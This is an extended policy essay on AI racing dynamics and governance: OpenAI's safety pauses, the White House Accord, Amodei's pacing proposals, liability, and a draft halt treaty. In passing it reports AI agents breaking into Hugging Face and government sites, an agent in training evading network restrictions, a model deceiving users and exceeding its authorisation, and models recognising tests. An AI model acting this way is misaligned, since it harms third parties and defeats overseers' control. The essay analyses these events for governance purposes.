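Each promise makes sense under one of the two models above. A company that delays while it is ahead behaves like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race when capabilities are public. A company that holds back once it is sure the others will too behaves like a hunter who stays at his post. But neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the race model predicts the fewest precautions.

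Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to think it was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not honour. They still worry that the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to campaign for regulation. Anthropic did less of this in early 2026 than its argument implied it should, but Amodei went much further in his essays in September and November.

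### OpenAI's pauses

Semafor reported that around the time of Anthropic's decision, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. OpenAI slowed down anyway a few months later.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued with smaller ones, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Some rivals did not follow, and PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI soon sped up again, and in early September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

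On 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This led to the September pause mentioned earlier, during which OpenAI also stopped running its most powerful models with access to tools. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

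Three days after announcing this second pause, on the eve of its annual developer conference, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model deceived users more often than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what they had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety involved "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Making the model more persistent on difficult tasks had apparently also made it more likely to overstep.

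Neither version of the two-company example predicts that OpenAI would stop without knowing what its rivals were doing. In both, a company that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so it should never stop without that knowledge. The most likely explanation is that a company loses much less from a short pause than the example assumes, while OpenAI could have lost a great deal from another break-in.

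The results support this. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to thezvi's *AI #195* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third that month, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Although OpenAI had paused twice and cancelled a release within three months, it was still ahead of a rival that had kept releasing models. It is too early to tell how much Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks will set it back, because the delayed model has not yet appeared.

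Caution also takes computing power on an ongoing basis. OpenAI says that monitoring what its most capable models do takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what those models use, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. A pessimistic assumption is that this would cut all of a company's useful computing power by a factor of 1.2. If algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given capability tenfold each year, the company would then fall about four weeks behind a rival that did no monitoring. If progress is only threefold a year, the delay would be about two months, and a company can survive either delay.

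These pauses are much weaker evidence about long ones. Each lasted weeks, followed an embarrassing incident, and ended when OpenAI chose. No frontier company has paused for a year. Outlook Business reports that Pachocki hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until shared standards exist, but an agreement would be more reliable than that hope.

### Which game the companies are playing

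Calls for a joint slowdown do not show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in whether a company would keep racing once its rivals had really stopped. OpenAI helped to word the employees' petition of July 2026, according to Axios, and both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan. But joint restraint beats a joint race in both games, so a company that meant to cheat would also ask for it.

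With trillions of dollars at stake, racing alone would probably be tempting enough to make it a prisoner's dilemma, at least for a company that considered its own models safe. This matters less than it seems, because companies are subject to governments that can change the payoffs. At present the companies cannot easily do so themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. (Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.)

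Small penalties would not be enough to deter companies from breaking the rules. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If a company worth $1.75 trillion could raise its value by just 1% by breaking a rule, its shareholders would gain $17.5 billion. The largest possible fine would be smaller than that gain unless the company's turnover exceeded about $580 billion. The power to take a model off the market is a much better deterrent because it removes the reason for breaking the rule.

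The US government has shown that it can restrain AI companies. In the summer of 2026, it made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies complied and stayed in business. These interventions restricted access to finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

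### Washington and Beijing

No court or regulator can fine the United States or China, so governments have fewer ways to change each other's incentives. Their official statements also suggest that they would rather race alone than hold back together. President Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with President Xi Jinping. But according to the Los Angeles Times, he thinks fears about AI are overblown, and he told reporters after the meeting that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China "by a lot" and meant to stay there.

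China officially favours international cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for it. Yet China dismissed the American executives' call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. This reaction is understandable even if Chinese leaders share the executives' fears, because freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead. Letting China catch up first would end that lead, which is what Trump most wants to keep. The two governments would therefore have to agree on what each would give up, and they would have to learn to trust each other's inspections. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai concludes, as Anthropic does, that a pause would work only if both countries took part, but this is an academic opinion, not government policy.

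AI's military value is clearest in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found flaws in widely used software that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. A state with such a model could repair its own systems and break into a rival's before the rival knew what to fix. Axios reports that this discovery prompted the Trump administration to supervise AI releases. But a government may restrict what its companies sell to keep the ability for itself, so such restrictions are not evidence that it will restrain its own military.

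Trump's remark also unintentionally supports restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who is far ahead can take full precautions without losing. If the United States has a large lead, it could give up part of it for safety and still finish first. American officials who fear any slowdown have to argue that the lead is small, and Axios reports that Chinese models with published weights are closing the gap. If the lead is that small, the United States could probably slow down alone for only a matter of months.

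For states, then, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description at present, mainly because their leaders do not seem to believe that the race could end in disaster for the winner. An accident could quickly change this belief, and the payoffs with it. Even then, each side would want proof that the other had stopped, which is why the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on verification. The talks the governments have planned are much more modest, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for keeping them that way.

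### Five earlier technologies

People have faced similar pressures before, and the results varied.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which replaced the moratorium with safety rules graded by risk. Only a few laboratories could do this work then, and it earned almost nothing. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing rivals to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The authorities later relaxed the rules because the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

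**Biological weapons.** The United States abandoned its biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons worldwide but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

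The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades, which is the best historical evidence for the view that agreements are worthless. But the United States, which held back, did not lose as a result. Germ weapons are slow and hard to aim, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter their use. A rival that broke an agreement on superintelligence might gain far more.

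**Nuclear weapons.** The United States started its bomb project because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else kept working, so good information about a rival did not end the race. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compares AI to this project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

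Although states did not prevent nuclear weapons, they later limited how many countries had them and, eventually, how many each country kept. This restraint was more successful than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

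**Human germline editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A year later a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The technique needs only a modest laboratory, so no government can be sure of preventing its use. Yet no other researcher had announced such a birth by the end of 2024. Most parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead, and editing offered little profit. The lack of profit may not last, because start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025.

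**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Each country gained from producing them while everyone shared the damage, which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed these incentives by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later by paying poorer members to switch. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. When emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

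### Where AI differs

The table compares these cases with frontier AI on four points that seem to matter most.

| Technology | Profit or power given up | Ease of detecting a breach | Possible makers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small at the time | Low | Few laboratories | Safer experiments |
| Biological weapons | Small for nuclear powers | Very low | Many states | Other weapons |
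| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Fairly high | Few states | Protection by a nuclear ally |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Low until a birth | Many laboratories | Embryo screening |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate | High | Few large producers | Other chemicals |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Fair for big training runs, low for research | Few companies for now | Existing and specialised models, in part |

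These five cases disprove the claim that competition always defeats limits. They also suggest that no single condition is necessary for restraint to succeed. Nuclear restraint had some success despite enormous stakes, and germline editing stayed rare even though violations were caught only after the fact. But five cases cannot show how often restraint succeeds, and these may be well known because they were unusual.

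AI is harder to limit than nuclear weapons or CFCs, mainly because it offers both large profits and military power. Nuclear weapons have almost no commercial market, and CFCs offered no military advantage. A limit on AI has to satisfy both investors and defence ministries. It also has to separate good uses from dangerous ones within the same product, whereas refrigerators work just as well when CFCs are replaced with another gas.

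Other conditions favor restraint. For now, only a few companies make frontier models, and they depend on even fewer chip factories. A limit on the next model would also let companies keep selling the ones they have, so customers would lose only improvements they did not yet rely on. Most importantly, a state that built a superintelligence it could not control would be among the first victims, whereas a state that cheated on the biological weapons treaty could hope to aim its anthrax at someone else. A government that believes in this danger therefore has a reason for caution even if it does not trust its rival.

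Delay makes restraint harder in AI than it did in the ozone case. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the chemicals became no more tempting to produce in that time. AI models improve every few months, and as algorithms become more efficient, more companies will be able to build dangerous ones. A government that waits thirteen years for an agreement would have to persuade more companies to give up something much more valuable.

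## Rules that slow or supervise development without stopping it

A government can supervise companies on its own territory without a treaty. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord on frontier AI, a review scheme that developers could decline, and several proposals for binding law. All of these let companies keep building more capable models, but under outside scrutiny or at a slower pace. They differ mainly in who enforces them and what a company loses by breaking them.

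### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
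2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The design is reasonable because each layer can catch failures in the one below. One OpenAI training run continued for two and a half hours after a monitor raised the alarm. The second layer is meant to find faults like this, where the monitor works but the response fails.

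The accord's wording is much weaker than its design. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a statement. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards. One closing sentence is firmer than this criticism suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, though each company decides what "this" involves.

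By law, the investment committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord does badly on all four.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord is unlikely to have much effect. Verification would depend on the outside auditors, but Business Standard notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky points out that key terms such as "alignment" are not defined. The accord also has no deadlines, which makes monitoring hard, and the auditors report to the board of the company they audit. There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and David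 Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

The accord may still be useful as a first draft of a law. Its signatories accept that it may one day make sense to make the four layers legally binding, and a company that has endorsed outside audits will find it harder to argue that compulsory ones are unworkable. The audits could also reduce the pressure to race, but only if the reports went beyond the company's own directors to a regulator or to rivals, because each company could then have some confidence that the others were holding back too.

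### Broken promises and existing powers

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises independent audits but never holds any may well be deceiving its customers.

Facebook's history shows that this route works, but slowly. After the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, Facebook accepted a binding order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first offence usually leads only to an order, and large fines come when the company violates it. Even a $5 billion fine would be less than 0.3% of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading.

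The FTC would have more trouble enforcing the accord, because it would need a false or misleading statement, and a sentence about what companies "should" do is rarely either. It is easier to enforce a specific claim, such as Anthropic's statement that it waits 14 days before a new model helps to build the next one. Unfortunately, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Two years earlier Ferguson had objected when the agency penalised Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that customers could use to fake reviews. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's customers would have done the faking, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan,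 in *A view from DC*, concludes that consumer protection law covers what a company's autonomous agents do but that criminal hacking law may not. (Hacking laws generally require intent, and perhaps no employee intended the break-in.)

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, distrusts the investigation. She notes that Ferguson has said only President Trump decides what the agency does, according to *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, an ABC News story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. If so, whether a company is penalized for breaking a promise may depend on its standing with the White House.

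### Reviews before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. Officials can still learn how to test models from voluntary reviews, but a company with a worrying model has the strongest reason to decline one.

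The government also has a far stronger tool in export controls, which Congress designed for another purpose. Officials used them to halt two Anthropic models, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the controls are certainly enforceable. However, export law mainly governs what foreigners can obtain. It offers little basis for action against a model that its developer uses only internally, and it does not specify which safeguards would be enough.

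### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a group against targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

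Critics of delay often ask how the extra time would be used. Amodei concedes that this question had no good answer in 2023 because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Current models show many such faults, and Amodei thinks another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but it assumes that researchers can still learn from models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

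The September essay proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The November essay set out five principles for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports them mostly in Amodei's words. The table compares these principles with Anthropic's own practice, as *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) describes it.

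| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed outsiders, and government power to block training, internal use or release | Held back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better |
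| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's, at every frontier company | Admitted outside evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | Blocks on models that reach capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

Deutscher (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights.

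The fifth principle resembles OpenAI's proposal for successive thresholds, but it specifies who would enforce them. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a federal agency would set the thresholds and could block a model that lacked the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. The agency would therefore not have to prove that a catastrophe was coming, which would usually be impossible. Amodei prefers such blocks to caps on computing power. Unlike caps, blocks would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but officials would have to judge both what a model can do and how good its safeguards are, and the tests for this are still poor.

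Anthropic had lobbied for a different approach. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a 37-page draft bill that the company promoted in Congress until the draft leaked in October. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the proposal in Amodei's essay would leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked the essay but wants to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). That seems the right standard, and so far Amodei's speed limit has not been written into a bill or found a sponsor.

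### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator examines the training process as well as the finished model, reports incidents, and checks whether the company follows its safety practices. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

The nonprofit METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its main finding, according to Tech Trenches, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the extra speed to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could hardly have measured this from public releases. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers have to take much of the finding on trust.

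Evaluators have not received everything an employee would see, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A bank supervisor can demand documents and punish a bank that withholds them. An evaluator such as METR has access only with the company's permission and risks losing it by pushing too hard. A company that refuses a request risks only bad publicity. A law could fix this fairly cheaply, because it would need only a right of access and a penalty for obstruction, not new technology.

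### What a waiting period can achieve

Amodei compares the proposed wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A simple calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose the current model would need 180 days to do the research for the next generation, and a new model does the same work k times as fast. During a wait of W days, the current model carries on alone. The new model then does the rest, so the total time in days is:

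W + (180 − W) ÷ k

| Speed of new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 144 | 147 | 156 | 162 |
| 2 times | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

The wait slows research very little if the new model is only slightly faster. But if the new model is a sudden leap, a 90-day wait stretches 18 days of research to more than three months, and even Anthropic's 14 days would add 70%.

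But the wait does not permanently cap the speed of progress. After its 90-day wait, the ten-times-faster model could prepare another generation in 18 days without help from any newer model. The rule does guarantee people 90 days to examine any much more capable model before it works on its successors. This is useful only if somebody examines the model and has the power to extend the wait, and Amodei's proposal would let an agency do so.

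A waiting period is easier to check than most limits on capability. An evaluator needs computer logs that show which model did which work, and does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. Legislators would still have to close several gaps:

- A company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, so that none was "significantly" more capable. The law could compare each one with the last model that had served a full wait.
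- A half-trained model may already be good enough to do research, so the wait should cover versions saved during training.
- Anthropic exempts safety and security work, and draws the line between that and other research itself. Much research serves both purposes.

Tech Trenches adds that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks that Anthropic keeps to its 14 days. For now, the company would face no penalty for breaking the promise unless a regulator treated it as deceptive.

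Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The company said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

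Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but the company also disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that some date moved. Losing six weeks matters if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect was not yet visible, because Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual.

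### Who would gain from supervision

David Sacks calls compulsory testing a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait years for approval, as new drugs and aircraft do, while China overtook the United States. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) adds that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than newcomers. The accord lends some support to this argument, because a law that copied it would require what the six companies already do.

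Whether the rules would hurt newcomers depends mostly on the compute threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million hours of H100 time. At an assumed rent of $2 per hour, that costs about $112 million, and a developer with that budget can probably afford a few million dollars for evaluators. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $11 million, so the same evaluators would cost ten times as much relative to the run. A critic quoted by Hot Air says Anthropic's sample legislation used the lower threshold, although current frontier models take around 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is accurate, the critic is right to object, but the remedy is to raise the threshold.

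Queues for approval are harder to avoid. A law could treat a model as approved if the agency missed a deadline, but then an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. A better law would charge companies fees to fund enough examiners, and let the companies continue less risky work while they wait.

The officials may have interests of their own. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the people who would control the switch. This is not quite fair, since Amodei wants decisions to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret judgements, but the concern is legitimate, especially if a president directs the agency. The government used export controls to halt models in 2026, so the power Le Pogam fears already exists. A law with published criteria, appeals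 to a court and several licensed evaluators would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. The law should also stop companies from choosing their own examiners, since Hot Air's complaint about close ties between Anthropic and its auditors has some merit even without the surrounding gossip.

### Agreements between rivals

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told AI companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. Under American antitrust law, an agreement among them to train smaller models could look like an illegal limit on output. Presidential approval doesn't offer much protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known and approved. Regular meetings under the White House accord could therefore create some legal risk if the companies discussed how quickly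 to develop models as well as how to test them.

Antitrust law is a much greater obstacle to private agreements between companies than to other limits. A company may slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that limits the pace of development, and they can obey that law without any agreement between them. Congress could also exempt narrow kinds of cooperation, such as sharing reports of dangerous behaviour. The exemption should not cover prices or customers, or companies could use safety as a pretext for a cartel.

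### Rivals abroad, and whether slowing is enough

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. One of them, Moonshot AI, published a model in November that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment, remote use of data centres, theft of model weights and distillation of American models. Large-scale chip smuggling shows that these measures would only partly work.

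By the calculation above, a 90-day wait adds roughly 45 days to each generation if new models work twice as fast. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so the wait would use it up after about four to eight generations if China did not slow down. But Chinese companies that learn by copying American models would also slow somewhat. Speed limits in one country thus provide limited time, which that country could use to negotiate.

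Other critics think the plan does far too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The table supports him, because with a model twice as fast and a 60-day wait, the next generation takes 120 days instead of the 180 that the current model would need. The fifth principle could do more, since an agency could refuse to let any company pass a threshold, but that depends on how strict the thresholds are.

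According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator who judges models one by one may give dangerous companies a "stamp of approval". This is a good argument against treating approval as proof of safety, but a less convincing one against having a regulator, who could refuse permission whenever the evidence was poor. The critics mainly doubt that officials would dare to refuse often with so much money at stake.

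### Liability

Liability rules leave development alone and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposed in October 2025 to rely on common law, which courts already apply to AI. It also proposed mandatory disclosure and a three-year block on certain state laws. Liability is attractive because no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. Companies know their models best and would take precautions to avoid paying. Liability also needs no compute threshold, so it covers small developers and narrow models that other rules miss. A legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

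This works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that a catastrophe cannot be compensated afterwards, and that limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1.75 trillion, its owners' expected loss is at most $17.5 billion, less than a fifth of the expected harm. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

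Compulsory insurance would help with the middle range, because insurers would inspect companies before covering them. Victims would still have to prove which model harmed them and, under the usual rules, that its developer was careless. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, so a careless company could still be liable even if it complied with a safety law. Combining the two makes sense, because inspectors' reports would give victims evidence they could hardly collect themselves.

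### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the effort into resilience, which includes stronger cyberdefences, better reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and wide access to AI for defenders. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. They also think safety depends less on a model than on how people use it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so the best defence against fraud is in email filters and browsers. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce, they argue, and would make society fragile, because a single failure could then affect everyone.

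These measures are worthwhile on almost any view of AI, and they can be adopted without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence. The 18,000 security issues at Anthropic suggest that even a rich and worried company has a lot to repair.

The events of 2026 fit less well with the claim that there is plenty of time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of a testing environment, so the slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses offered no protection. Defenders also need a head start, so slowing the release of a model can be part of a policy of resilience. Each week that attackers lacked a model like Anthropic's Mythos gave defenders time to repair the flaws Mythos had found, although an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it.

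Resilience also works only if society survives the first serious harm and learns from it. That is realistic for fraud and most cyberattacks, less realistic for an engineered pandemic, and unrealistic for a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider loss of control too speculative to justify drastic restrictions. Anyone who gives it even a few per cent chance will want both better defences and a way to stop a dangerous model before someone builds it.

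## Halting development, or keeping the ability to halt it

The rules discussed so far would let companies keep building more capable models as long as they met certain conditions. A halt would forbid this until people knew how to build such models safely. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty with fifteen articles that sets out a detailed plan for a halt.

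### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would lead a coalition that any other country could join. The two would form an executive council, which could admit more members and would act only by consensus. A technical body would organise inspections and update the rules. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a machine for that ability, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Enforcers would have to prove only how much computation someone had used.

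The two main limits are a monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP and a strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate limit applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of these models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The costs in the table assume H100 chips that run at half speed and rent for $2 an hour.

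| Training computation | Rule | Cost of such a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under $11,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report of code and data, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | $11,000 to $1.1 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with some exemptions | Over $1.1 million |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over $110,000 |

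The middle band would cover a lot of ordinary research. A university group can easily spend $11,000 on a training run, and an inspector from each of two rival powers would have to approve it. The technical body may presume approval for work it considers safe, and it would probably have to do so often.

A different problem with the limit on further training is that people could break it unnoticed. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored sites, would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about five months to reach 10²³. Someone could therefore download a powerful older model and illegally improve it on unmonitored chips.

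People could keep using the models they already have. The technical body could also exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even if they exceed the strict threshold. Research would face tighter rules. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would control or prohibit work on more capable general-purpose models, cheaper ways to train them, more efficient AI chips, and training spread over many sites. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain unrestricted.

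Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the work stopped.

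Scher and colleagues model much of this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed it, left and then built them too. Scher and colleagues concede that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because they regard even one built outside the agreement as comparable to a full nuclear war.

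### What its drafters doubt

Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at once, but they say the political will does not exist. They expect that to change once leaders understand the danger. They say many experts consider a 10% chance of human extinction about right, and they argue that no government accepts anything close to such a risk from nuclear power. The comparison is convincing only to someone who believes the estimate, and President Trump compares such warnings to exaggerated predictions about climate change.

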